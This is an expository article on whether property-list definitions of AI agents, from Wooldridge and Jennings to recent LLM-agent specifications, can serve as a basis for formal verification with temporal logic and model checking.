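# Whether agent definitions that list properties can support formal verification of AI systems

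## What an agent definition says and what formal verification proves

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. The word now mostly means an LLM agent, a system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and a program runs the model in a loop with tools and memory. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Most of the definitions they have proposed are property lists, which count a system as an agent if it perceives, acts, pursues goals, adapts to change and so on.

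Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a mathematical description of a system satisfies a precise requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. LLM agents are a newer target, and a pressing one, because they take irreversible actions such as payments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on how to specify, verify and enforce what such agents do.

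An agent definition lists the properties of an agent, and formal verification proves properties of systems. The word "property" means something different in each case, and whether a verifier could start from the definition depends a good deal on that difference.

### The forms a property list can take

The list that later work borrows from most is about thirty years old. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt had remarked that "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers in the way that "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of AI. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, worried that without some discussion the term would decay into noise, and they set out two notions of it. Their "weak" notion has four properties:

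- *autonomy*: the system runs without people or other systems directly intervening, and has some control over what it does and over its internal state;
- *social ability*: it exchanges messages with other agents, and perhaps with people, in some kind of communication language;
- *reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds to changes there in good time;
- *pro-activeness*: it also takes the initiative, in a way that looks directed at goals.

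The "strong" notion adds concepts that people normally apply to one another, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A strong agent is a system that somebody either conceptualises or implements in those terms. The two are very different, because an engineer who implements beliefs puts them into the program as data, while an observer can conceptualise almost anything as having beliefs. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat a well-known example of a light switch described as having beliefs. They also mention attributes that only some researchers include (mobility, truthfulness, benevolence, rationality), and refer readers to Goodwin (1993) for formal definitions of various others. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Inference* that AI research inherited the weak notion.

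Read strictly, the weak notion gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A system with all four properties is an agent, and a system that lacks any of them is not:

agent(x) ↔ autonomous(x) ∧ social(x) ∧ reactive(x) ∧ proactive(x)

A definition of this form is refuted by a single agent that lacks one of the listed properties, or a single non-agent that has them all. Some recent definitions apply the strict form only to the minimum requirements for being an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements of every agent, calls that minimum "a floor, not a score", and allows for degrees of agency above it.

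Other lists make sense only as clusters, where a system must have most of the properties but no particular one is required. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) collected characteristics that researchers had proposed, including goal-orientation, flexibility, continuous running, a believable personality, adaptiveness and mobility. They acknowledged that no existing agent had all of them, that several prototypes had a substantial fraction, and that there was little agreement on which mattered more. Their own prototype, the Internet Softbot, took a request in general terms and worked out which Unix and Internet commands would satisfy it. It was goal-directed, flexible and self-starting, but only rudimentarily communicative and adaptive. It rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed a reboot, and it could not move between machines, which its makers saw no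 reason for it to do. The Softbot is clearly an agent if the list is read as a cluster, though not if every property is required. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) applies a more developed version of this idea, taken from the philosophy of science, to the evaluation of AI. In this version, the properties tend to occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together, and the category has no sharp boundary, as with biological species.

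A list can also consist of dimensions on which a system scores higher or lower. Dung uses five in *Understanding Artificial Agency*: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Each system is then a point in a five-dimensional space, and it may be impossible to say which of two systems is "more" of an agent.

A theorem about every agent requires a definition that determines whether each system is an agent. Strict conditions determine this directly. Lists of cluster properties or dimensions don't, because they leave some numbers unspecified. For a cluster, someone must first decide how many properties are enough and how much each one weighs, and for a set of dimensions, someone must first set a threshold.

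### Programs that slip through

Strict conditions can still be too broad to exclude ordinary software. In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) checked about ten definitions then in circulation for this problem. The best-known one, from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, then reading input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent.

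Their usual test case was a payroll program. One definition required a complex, dynamic environment and a set of goals, and they could not tell whether that excluded a payroll program. IBM's definition required "some degree of independence", which a payroll program that called itself on a certain day each month might meet. A payroll program could also meet the weak notion if it were given a graphical interface and a crude communication language. Wooldridge and Jennings had made a similar complaint about other people's definitions in an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, where they observed that a transistor can meet the criterion of "autonomous rational action".

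Franklin and Graesser then gave their own definition of an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and part of it, and that senses the environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify, and Franklin and Graesser accepted them as agents. They also accepted that whether a system is an agent depends on its environment. For example, a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a room without light. They thought that concepts about the real world have fuzzy boundaries, and that their definition was bound to fail in borderline cases.

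Lengthening a list of properties helps less than one might expect, because "sense", "environment" and "agenda" are about as loose as "agent". Anyone who wants to prove something from the list has to define those words first, and the definitions determine whether a payroll program counts as an agent.

### System model, specification and proof

Formal verification has three parts. The *system model* is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and the steps between them. The *specification* is a requirement written in a formal language. The *proof* establishes that the model satisfies the specification. From the 1960s people wrote such proofs by hand, using axioms and rules of inference, but this did not scale to large programs. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe a method in which a program, the model checker, searches all the states of the system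 model for a violation of the specification. If the search finishes without finding one, this establishes that the model satisfies the specification as firmly as a handwritten proof would. If the model checker finds a violation, it prints the sequence of states that led there, called a *counterexample*. Some engineers use model checkers for this feature alone.

Specifications usually concern order in time, so they are usually written in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G*p* ("always *p*") means that *p* holds in every state from now on. F*p* ("eventually *p*") means that *p* holds in some state, now or later. Other operators express "in the next state" and "until".

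These formulas describe *runs*, where a run is one sequence of states (and actions, if the model records them) that the system can go through. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite runs, treating a run that stops as if it repeated its last state forever. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. This is the second meaning of "property" mentioned above. For example, "never pays without approval" is the set of runs in which every payment has approval. It is far from obvious which set of runs, if any, corresponds to autonomy, which is a trait that somebody ascribes to a system.

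Properties of runs come in two basic kinds:

- A *safety property* prohibits something bad. If a run violates it, there is a point in the run at which the bad thing has happened and after which no continuation can repair it. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning α such that no continuation of α lies in *P*.
- A *liveness property* demands that something good happens sooner or later. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because the good thing may still come. Formally, every finite beginning α has some continuation that lies in *P*.

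Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Tea is served eventually, and until then the kettle stays on" combines a safety property, which prohibits something (the kettle must not go off before the tea is served), with a liveness property, which requires something (the tea must eventually be served). Specifiers need both kinds because, as the newsletter Computer Things notes, a system that does nothing satisfies all its safety properties.

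### A refund assistant

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to handle refunds. The assistant has four parts: a language model that reads customers' messages and proposes actions, a program that calls the model in a loop and carries out its proposals, a memory that holds the conversation and a note of the next step, and a payment tool that sends the money. The shop's rule is that no refund goes out before a manager approves it.

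For one refund, the state in the system model records three yes-or-no facts: *requested*, *approved* and *paid*. That makes eight possible states, and at the start all three facts are false. The rule becomes

G(paid → approved)

or, in words, "always, if paid then approved". It has the same shape as an example that Dantas and colleagues give for LLM agents, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which forbids access to data in any state where the agent has not authenticated itself. In the run that the shop intends, the three facts become true in the order requested, approved, paid.

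The system model doesn't need an exact description of how the language model behaves, which nobody can write. Some of the verification systems in the survey treat the LLM as a "non-deterministic oracle", meaning that it may return any available action whenever the program calls it, and the search has to explore what follows from each one. The rule must then hold because of which actions the surrounding program allows, whatever the LLM returns.

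Suppose that program has a fault. When it asks the manager for approval, it immediately writes "next step: pay" to memory, then waits for the answer. If nothing goes wrong, the events happen in the right order. But if the program crashes while waiting and then restarts, it reads that entry, treats the approval step as finished, and lets a payment through. In the system model, this restart is a step from the state where only *requested* is true to one where *requested* and *paid* are true and *approved* is false.

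1. In the start state *paid* is false, so the rule holds. One step leads on: the customer asks for a refund.
2. In the next state only *requested* is true, and the rule still holds. Two steps lead on, the manager's approval and the restart.
3. The approval leads to a state that satisfies the rule. The restart leads to one that violates it, so the model checker stops and prints the run: start, requested, paid.

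The run still breaks the rule if the manager approves the refund a minute later, because one of its states has already violated it. The engineer repairs the program by having it write the note only after the approval arrives. This removes the faulty step from the model, and a new search reaches four states, finds the rule true in all of them and ends. The result covers every run of the model, however long, but nothing outside the model. If the engineer had forgotten to include restarts in the model, the search would have found no violation in the faulty program either.

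The rule is a safety property, so an assistant that never paid anybody would satisfy it. The shop will also want every request to get an answer, which the three facts cannot express because a manager may properly refuse. With a fourth fact, *answered*, the specification is G(requested → F answered). Even the repaired assistant violates it if the manager never replies. The counterexample is a run that stays in the waiting state forever, so the engineer has to add either a time limit to the program or an assumption to the model that managers eventually reply.

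Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so twenty facts give just over a million. Clarke and colleagues mention about that size for models whose states a computer can list one by one. Components that run side by side also multiply the number of states, so *n* processes with *m* states each may have *m* to the power *n* states together. This is the state explosion problem. Most research on model checking since the 1980s has been an attempt to contain it by representing large sets of states compactly and by leaving out detail.

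### Defining properties and required properties

The refund assistant meets the weak notion of agency fairly comfortably. It works without step-by-step supervision, exchanges messages with customers and managers, responds to requests, and pursues the goal of settling them. The faulty version does the same and differs in only one step of the system model, so even a rigorous proof that the assistant is an agent would hold for both. A system can also follow the rule without being an agent. A script that runs once a night and pays every refund on the approved list never breaks G(paid → approved), but like a payroll program, it is not an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition.

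A *defining property*, such as pursuing a goal, makes a system an agent, while a *required property*, such as never paying without approval, is one the system ought to have. Verification of LLM agents almost always concerns required properties. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) introduce agents through a short list of properties, as autonomous entities that perceive, reason and act to achieve goals. They then state 30 properties in temporal logic for a system that splits a user's task among several agents. In their running example, a financial planner, no investment may go ahead before another component has calculated the risk, and every request must eventually get a response. Neither requirement is about perceiving, reasoning or having goals.

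Some lists mix defining properties with required ones. Veracity, one of the optional attributes that Wooldridge and Jennings record, is the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information. This is reasonable as a required property. But if it is part of the definition, a system that lies is a non-agent rather than a defective agent, so a rule that covers "all agents" does not apply to it.

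A definition can still help a verifier in three ways, the first of which is to supply vocabulary for specifications. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) found that the concept of an agent was not enough for this by itself, because a system that runs on a neural network can act autonomously, and so count as an agent, while its reasons stay opaque. They turned to BDI agents, which are programs that store their beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data. A verifier can prove that such a program never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They note that this guarantee covers the program's decisions but not the overall effects of those decisions. For example, if the note in the refund assistant's memory counts as a belief that approval has come in, the faulty version never pays without believing it has approval, yet it still sends out money that nobody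 approved.

A definition can also supply the *system model*. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides for Wooldridge's textbook on multi-agent systems, defines an agent as a function that takes the history so far and returns an action, and the environment as a function that takes the history and returns the possible next states. Together they determine a set of runs, and a specification assigns each run a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. This is most of what one needs to set up a proof, though it is nearly useless for telling agents from other things, since a thermostat qualifies as an agent.

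Lastly, a definition can fix the scope of a specification. If the shop requires every agent with access to the payment tool to obtain approval, somebody has to decide which programs count as agents. Under a definition as loose as the textbook one, the rule covers every program that can send money, which may be what the shop wants. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the rule doesn't cover the nightly script, so the script could read from the wrong list without violating it.

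## The view that a formal list of properties can be the basis of a proof

If "goal" and "perceive" are as loose as "agent", the obvious remedy is to define them mathematically and work out what the definitions imply. A few researchers did this on paper in the early 1990s. A group centred on Liverpool later built a tool that proves statements about what an agent program believes and intends, and since 2025 researchers have tried to write a comparable list for LLM agents. The definitions refer to different things in each case, which largely determines what anyone can prove from them.

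### Success, capability and perception

In *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, Goodwin (1993) wanted to give builders of robots and software agents a vocabulary as exact as that of logicians. He wrote the definitions in Z, a specification language based on set theory, so that a program could check them for syntax and type errors.

Goodwin starts from the idea that an agent exists to perform a task. Every property of an agent must therefore refer to a task and an environment, and whether the agent succeeds depends only on its observable behaviour. "Go outside and open your umbrella if it is raining" is an admissible task, but "Go outside and see whether it is raining" is not, because nobody can tell from outside what the agent has concluded.

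The definitions need some machinery:

- The *environment* is a set of possible external states, with a function that takes the current state and the agent's influence on it and returns the next state. Goodwin deals with chance by writing the result of every future coin flip into a hidden part of the state, which no agent can perceive.
- The *task* consists of an environment, a set of initial states and a set of desired histories, which are the finite sequences of external states that count as accomplishing it.
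- The *agent* has sensors, a controller and effectors. At each step the sensors turn the external state into a percept, the controller turns the percept and its memory into a command and a new memory, and the effectors turn the command into an influence on the environment.

Given all this, the initial state determines everything that happens afterwards. Let *S* be an agent together with its task, and let run(*S*, *w*) be the infinite history that follows when *S* starts in state *w*. In ordinary notation, three of Goodwin's definitions are:

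successful(S) ↔ for every initial state w, some finite beginning of run(S, w) is a desired history

capable(S) ↔ there is a successful S′ with the same task and effectors as S

perceptive(S) ↔ there is a successful S′ with the same task, effectors and sensors as S

A robot with an arm that can open an umbrella but no way to sense rain is capable, because a robot with the same arm and better sensors would succeed. It is not perceptive, because no controller could do the job with its sensors. "Reactive", a word researchers disagreed widely about, turns out to mean the same as "successful" for tasks that an agent either accomplishes or doesn't, since an agent that responds too slowly fails. An agent is "reflexive" if a controller with a single memory state, and so effectively no memory, would behave the same way.

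These definitions support a small theorem about every agent the framework covers, from thermostats to robots. If *S* is successful, then *S* itself is a successful system with the same task, effectors and sensors as *S*, so *S* is perceptive. Any system that shows *S* to be perceptive also has the same effectors as *S*, so *S* is capable. Hence no controller can make an agent succeed if its effectors are inadequate. The dictionary meaning of "capable" would not have been enough to prove this.

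Goodwin's definition of success requires only that *some* finite beginning of the run be among the histories that represent the task. That suits tasks that end, such as putting one block on top of another, but it causes a problem for maintenance tasks, which Goodwin also wants to cover. He represents the task of keeping a room between 20 and 22 degrees by the histories in which the temperature stays within those limits. Some of those histories are a single moment long, so a thermostat that starts in a room at 21 degrees succeeds immediately, even if it then lets the temperature fall below 20. Admitting only histories that last, say, a full day would fix this. But the refund assistant's rule, G(paid → approved), has no natural end. No finite stretch of good behaviour establishes that a program which runs indefinitely will never pay without approval, so Goodwin's definition can capture the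 rule only up to a deadline.

### How "sound" is built

The rest of Goodwin's list is about *deliberative* agents, which keep a model of the world in memory and plan with it. The model has two parts. The *project* relation holds what the agent expects each command to lead to, and the *interpret* relation holds which percepts it expects in which external states. The definitions are:

predictive(S) ↔ the project relation of S equals the correct one for its environment, sensors and effectors

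interpretive(S) ↔ the interpret relation of S equals the correct one

rational(S) ↔ whenever S replaces a plan p with a plan p′, it predicts that p′ will succeed from every initial state from which it predicted that p would

sound(S) ↔ predictive(S) ∧ interpretive(S) ∧ rational(S)

The correct project relation contains exactly the possible next states, ignoring differences in the hidden part of the state. So an agent that overlooks even one possible outcome of one command isn't predictive, and therefore isn't sound.

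An agent can be rational even if its model of the world is absurd, as long as it follows that model. Soundness also requires the model to be right, but a sound agent may still fail because its sensors or effectors are inadequate, or because its planner misses a plan that exists or finds it after the deadline. Goodwin called his definition of rationality "very restrictive", and also defined graded versions of most of these properties. For example, if each history has a numerical value, one agent is at least as successful as another if it does at least as well from every initial state. Many pairs of agents are incomparable on this measure, so he also defined expected performance, which weights the initial states by their probability.

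To prove a real robot sound, a verifier would need the correct project relation, which amounts to a complete mathematical description of the robot's surroundings. Proving rationality is much easier, because rationality depends only on the task, the agent's own model and how it revises its plans. Goodwin didn't attempt either proof. He left applying the framework to an actual agent for future work, and he excluded agents that learn, because his definitions assume that the agent's model stays the same while the agent works.

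Goodwin counts as an agent anything that somebody created to accomplish a task. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, used Z to say more about what makes something an agent. They sort all entities into three nested classes:

- An *object* has a set of attributes and a set of actions of which it is capable.
- An *agent* is an object with a non-empty set of goals, where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about.
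- An *autonomous agent* is an agent with a non-empty set of motivations, which are desires or preferences that can generate goals. Greed, for example, may generate the goal of robbing a bank.

This definition's condition, goals ≠ ∅, is precise, but a coffee cup meets it when somebody is using the cup to hold coffee and stops meeting it when the cup serves nobody's purpose. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea and has to judge whether somebody is still using it before clearing the table. They think a cup in use satisfies a goal without possessing one. The notation therefore defines what follows from having a goal, but an observer has to decide what has one. A verifier would prefer a system whose goals are written down.

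### Reading beliefs out of a program

BDI agents are such systems. A programmer gives the agent some initial beliefs and a library of plans, and each plan names the goal it serves, the beliefs under which it applies and the steps to take. If the refund assistant were a BDI agent, its plan for paying might look like this:

```
Goal(settle_refund) : Belief(approved), Belief(not paid)
    <- Action(send_money),
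       +Belief(paid)
```

If the assistant has the goal of settling the refund, and believes that the manager has approved it and that the money has not gone out, it sends the money and then adds the belief that it has paid.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe a model checker for programs of this kind, called AJPF. It extends Java PathFinder, which checks ordinary Java programs by running them on a special virtual machine that can go back to an earlier state of the program and continue differently from there. Most BDI languages run on Java, so AJPF can run the agent program itself and search its possible executions. The search goes roughly as follows:

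1. The agent completes one turn of its reasoning cycle. It takes in perceptions and messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next step.
2. AJPF looks up the agent's current beliefs, goals and actions, and compares them with the specification.
3. If the program could have continued in several ways, because a message might or might not have arrived or because another agent might have moved first, the virtual machine records the alternatives and returns to them later.
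4. If the program reaches a state that the search has already visited, AJPF abandons that branch and goes back to the last unexplored alternative.

The search ends when no alternatives remain or AJPF finds a counterexample. The engineer doesn't write a separate model of the agent, so they can't leave out part of its code by mistake. But for a robot or any other system that acts on the physical world, someone has to write a simplified environment in Java, and AJPF never explores an event that this environment doesn't produce.

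Specifications for AJPF combine temporal logic with five kinds of basic statement about an agent *a* and a simple fact *f*. Dennis and colleagues abbreviate them to single letters, and they are spelled out here because G already stands for "always":

- Believes(*a*, *f*) is true if *f* follows from the agent's stored beliefs, by the rules of its programming language.
- Goal(*a*, *f*) is true if *f* is in the agent's set of goals.
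- Intends(*a*, *f*) is true if *f* is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for achieving it.
- Does(*a*, *f*) is true if the last action that changed the environment was *f* and agent *a* performed it.
- Percept(*f*) is true if *f* holds in the environment.

Each of these has a definite answer in every state, and AJPF finds it by inspecting a data structure. The drawback is that "believes" means whatever the designer of the programming language made it mean, which may differ between languages. The specification language also cannot express one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs.

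These statements can express parts of the old property lists as specifications. A reasonable formal version of pro-activeness, one of the properties in Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, is G(Goal(*a*, *g*) → F Does(*a*, *g*)), which means that whenever the agent has the goal *g*, it eventually does *g*. Dennis and colleagues checked this formula. They don't present it as a test of agency, but their check is about as close as verification has come to proving that a running program has a defining property of agents.

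### What a check costs

They checked it on a small program that follows the contract net protocol, a standard scheme for sharing out work. A manager has a task and contacts the other agents in turn, those that can do the task volunteer, and the manager accepts the first offer. For three agents bidding to achieve one goal, *g*, the size of the search depended on the specification:

| Specification | In words | States |
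|---|---|---|
| F(Goal(a2, g) ∨ Goal(a3, g)) | Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually adopts the goal g | 79 |
| F(Intends(a2, g) ∨ Intends(a3, g)) | Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually has a plan for g | 79 |
| F Percept(g) | g eventually holds in the environment | 106 |
| F Believes(a1, g) | Agent 1 eventually believes that g holds | 152 |
| G(Goal(a2, g) → F Does(a2, g)) | Whenever agent 2 has the goal g, it eventually does g | 281 |

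These are very small numbers for model checking, but each state takes a long time to explore. In another case study, two robots clear garbage from a five-by-five grid, notionally on Mars. One robot searches for the two pieces of garbage and carries them to the other, which burns them. The specification was that the first robot eventually intends to continue checking the grid while believing that it is checking it. AJPF took nine hours to verify this and visited 23,655 states, fewer than one per second. An earlier project had translated the same scenario for Spin, a general-purpose model checker, which covered 333,413 states in 65 seconds.

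AJPF is slow because the virtual machine executes many Java instructions between one state of the agents and the next. Spin avoids this, but somebody first has to write a translation into its input language for each agent language, which Dennis and colleagues describe as tedious and error-prone. They also ran into state explosion as they added agents, and none of their examples had more than a handful. The timings are about fifteen years old, so a modern computer would run the checks faster, though faster hardware doesn't help much against exponential growth.

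### Why they verify choices and not outcomes

Most of this group's specifications are about what an agent believes and tries to do. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this approach with conventional verification, which tries to prove G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead try to prove G Believes(*a*, ¬bad), a statement about the agent alone.

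Supporters of this view have several reasons for verifying the agent's decisions rather than the physical world around it. Nobody has a precise model of the world, and a proof that covers it depends on assumptions that tend to be buried in the model, where the people who rely on the proof don't see them. The agent's decisions are also much easier to search. An aircraft's position varies continuously, but the decision-making software usually receives only a yes or no, such as whether the aircraft has crossed some threshold. The verifier can check every combination of these inputs without assuming which will occur. Control engineers can analyse the continuous part separately, using their own methods.

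Another reason comes from how people judge one another. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out in *Verifying autonomous systems* that we regard a person's conduct as safe if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest choice available. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe. If an agent program replaces the pilot, a verifier can prove that the program will try to keep the aircraft safe.

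In Goodwin's terms, they prove something like rationality and leave the agent's predictiveness and interpretiveness to others. They explicitly divide the old question of whether a system is correct into whether it chooses correctly given its beliefs and whether those beliefs are accurate, and they address only the first. This division is sensible because answering the second question would require the complete description of the environment that Goodwin's definition of "sound" presupposes.

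Their examples show what such proofs look like. For a robot that searches a collapsed building, they proved

G(Believes(can_leave) → Believes(found_human) ∨ Believes(area_empty))

so the robot never concludes that it may leave unless it believes that it has found somebody or that nobody is there. It may still miss a survivor under the rubble. If one adds the assumption that the sensors detect every survivor and the motors work, a stronger conclusion follows by ordinary logic: the robot finds the human or the area really is empty. The assumption then stands in plain view as a premise of the theorem.

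The researchers could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, because a leaking fuel line can knock it off, but they did prove that whenever it believes it is off the path, it eventually intends to return. Their failed attempt to prove that the satellite would always get back to its path under suitable conditions was at least as useful, because it exposed several bugs. In one, a new order arriving during a repair could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. For an unmanned aircraft, they translated three of the UK's Rules of the Air, one of which became G(Believes(taxiing) → Believes(clearance_given)). They say this kind of exercise can also reveal inconsistencies in the rules themselves.

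These specifications need careful wording. Dennis and colleagues explain G Believes(*a*, ¬bad) as meaning that the agent never believes something bad happens, but the formula requires the agent always to believe that it doesn't happen. An agent with no belief either way fits the explanation but violates the formula. For the refund assistant, "never pay while believing that approval is missing" allows payment when it has no information about approval, whereas "pay only while believing that approval has been given" doesn't.

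The principle that an agent should never choose what it believes to be unsafe is also hard to state in AJPF. Fisher, Dennis and Webster write it as a rule that if the agent believes *φ* eventually leads to something bad, it never intends *φ*. But AJPF accepts only simple facts inside Believes, with no "eventually" and no "if", so the programmer has to give the agent a ready-made belief such as unsafe(route_3), with rules for when to adopt it. If the programmer forgets a danger, the agent never believes that anything is unsafe because of it, and the proof still succeeds.

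### A list for agents built on language models

Allegrini and colleagues apply the same general method to systems in which a language model plans the work and hands parts of it to other agents and tools. Their immediate concern is that these systems use two communication standards at once, the Model Context Protocol for calling tools and the Agent2Agent protocol for delegating to other agents. Researchers had analysed the two separately, so nobody had a single description in which to state a rule about both.

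Their first model describes the *host agent*, the component that talks to the user and organises everything else. It is a list of eight items:

H = (A, E, T, R, C, O, C_L, S_H)

- A is the set of other agents to which the host can delegate, and E is the set of all external entities, which includes those agents and the tools.
- T is the set of user tasks, each of which pairs a request with a response.
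- R is a registry that records what each external entity can do.
- C is the core, which contains the language model and works out what the user wants.
- O is the orchestrator, which manages the division of the job into sub-tasks, runs them and combines the results.
- C_L is the communication layer, which carries the calls to external entities.
- S_H is the set of states that the whole host agent can be in.

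This list also defines an agent, but it lists components instead of traits like those in Wooldridge and Jennings's list. Nothing in it corresponds to autonomy or having goals. The plan for a job is a graph whose nodes are sub-tasks. An arrow from one sub-task to another means that the second has to wait for the first.

The second model describes a sub-task as a state machine with eleven states. A sub-task starts as *created*, waits if it depends on others, and becomes *ready*. If an external entity will do the work, the sub-task goes through *dispatching* before it is *in progress*; otherwise it goes straight to *in progress*. It then becomes *completed* or *failed*. After a failure the system may schedule a retry or select a fallback, and if nothing works the sub-task ends in *error*. The user can also cancel it. An ordinary program can record these states, unlike most of the concepts in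 earlier agent definitions.

The version at the 2026 ICLR conference has 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life of a sub-task, and an early version had 17 and 14. The authors write them partly in a temporal logic that also distinguishes between possible futures. In this logic, A means "in every possible future" and E means "in at least one", so AF is "eventually, whatever happens" and EF is "eventually, if things go a certain way". Simplified a little, four of the formulas are:

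- AG(request → AF response). Whenever the user makes a request, the host agent eventually responds, whatever happens in between.
- AG(invoke(e) → validated(e)). The host agent never calls an external entity that has not passed validation.
- G(state = completed → previous state = in progress). A sub-task can't be complete unless the system was working on it immediately before.
- EF response. It is possible to reach a state in which the host agent responds. This one, from the early version, is far weaker than the first formula, since a system that answers in one possible future and hangs in all the others satisfies it.

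The formula about validation depends on a module that checks external entities before the host agent uses them, and Allegrini and colleagues assume that this module exists and works correctly. A proof of the formula would therefore show that the host agent consults the module's result, but the module's ability to recognise a malicious tool, which is the hard part, would remain an assumption. The formula about responses has a similar problem. It would be false if an external agent never replied, so the list also includes fairness conditions, under which every call eventually receives an answer. Model checkers usually treat fairness conditions as assumptions about which runs to consider. If the conditions are read that way, the early version assumes in one line that every sub-task eventually yields a result and elsewhere lists the same claim as a property to verify.

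Allegrini and colleagues have not checked a system against the list, and they report no run of a model checker on either an implementation or their own two models. The section titled a case study explains which properties would guard against which attacks. To use the list for verification, they would need to derive a formal model from the code of a real system and check the properties against it, which they name as future work.

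The omission matters, because the rules in the early version contradict one another. One rule allows a sub-task to enter *dispatching* only if its previous state was *ready*. Another sends a sub-task from *retry scheduled* directly to *dispatching* if the retry policy permits. The sequence

ready, dispatching, in progress, failed, retry scheduled, dispatching

obeys the second rule and breaks the first, so no system in which a permitted retry ever takes place can satisfy both. Cancellation causes a similar problem. A *ready* sub-task that needs an external entity must eventually reach *dispatching*, but if the user cancels it first, it has to stay cancelled forever. A model checker would find both conflicts almost immediately in a model with eleven states.

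At least one formula also fails to match its description. According to the description, the language model builds the plan only after the system has looked up which external entities are available. The formula is AG(entities → AX plan), where AX means "in the next state, whatever happens". It allows the language model to build a plan without any lookup, which the description rules out. It also requires the language model to build a plan right after every lookup, which isn't in the description.

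None of this counts against writing such lists formally. If the retry rules had stayed in English in a design document, two engineers could have read them for years without noticing that the rules conflict. The errors are also easy to correct, but a formal list is still a draft until someone has run it through a checker.

### What takes the place of beliefs

Correcting every formula would still leave a more basic limitation. AJPF can prove things about belief because a belief in a BDI program is a table entry that the agent acts on. The payment plan above reads Belief(approved) before it sends any money, so the verifier inspects the same entry that determines the choice. Goals work the same way.

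There is no such table when a language model chooses. The model's weights and internal activity presumably encode something about whether the manager has approved the refund, but Believes(*a*, approved) has no entry to refer to. A verifier has to rely on what the surrounding program records. In the host agent model, these records are the user's intent as resolved by the core, the graph of sub-tasks, the state of each sub-task, the validation module's results and the calls to external entities.

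Some of these look like mental states, since the resolved intent resembles a goal and the graph a plan. But in a BDI program, the programmer writes the rules that lead from a goal to a plan, and the model checker examines those rules. In the host agent, the language model produces both the intent and the graph, and none of the formulas restricts how the graph follows from the intent. If a user asks the financial planner to invest $1,000 and the language model produces a sub-task to invest $10,000, the system can still satisfy every property on the list.

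The same gap affects the rule that the risk calculation must come before any investment. The closest formula on the list requires that a sub-task start only when it has no unfinished dependencies. But the dependencies are arrows in a graph that the language model draws. If the model leaves out the arrow from the risk calculation to the investment, the investment has no unfinished dependencies and can go first without violating the formula. To get the guarantee, an engineer would have to state the rule separately as a rule about the calls themselves, and write ordinary code that rejects any investment without a finished risk calculation.

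## The view that property lists are for classifying and comparing systems

Most people who write lists of agent properties today want to help researchers use "agent" for comparable systems and regulators say which products a rule covers, rather than to support proofs. For these purposes, the properties can be matters of degree, and a little vagueness does no harm as long as different people apply the list in roughly the same way.

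Proponents of this view want to clear up a real confusion about what "agent" means. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares the definitions of agentic AI in eleven regulatory and industry documents, including the EU AI Act, and finds technical inaccuracies in each. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes two papers about "agents" from a prominent AI conference, one on several language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and the other on programs that learned to play hide-and-seek by trial and error. A benchmark suited to one of these systems would be useless for the other.

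### Bent's minimum and her five dimensions

Bent's remedy is a minimum that every agent must meet, followed by a description of how far the system goes beyond it. She calls what she measures "agenticness", because "agency" suggests acting intentionally in a moral or social sense. The minimum has three requirements:

- *Environmental impact*: the system can act in ways that "meaningfully and persistently alter its environment", and somebody or something can observe the changes.
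- *Goal-directed behaviour*: the system serves defined objectives, adapts them to its environment and pursues them through several planned steps. Optimising a fixed target isn't enough.
- *State awareness*: the system keeps an up-to-date representation of its environment, uses it in decisions and retains it between interactions.

A system that passes then receives one of three levels on each of five dimensions. Bent explains the levels mostly through examples:

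| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Robotic arm that picks parts from fixed places | Delivery robot that steers around obstacles | Household robot that cooks |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Stock system that adjusts to urgent orders | Project assistant that balances deadlines and staff | Teaching system that sets its own goals for a student |
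| Temporal coherence | Smart home that remembers recent settings | Assistant that keeps context across conversations | Research system that draws on failures from months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | Document classifier that its makers retrain in batches | Quality control that adjusts to new products | Traffic system that applies one district's lessons to another |
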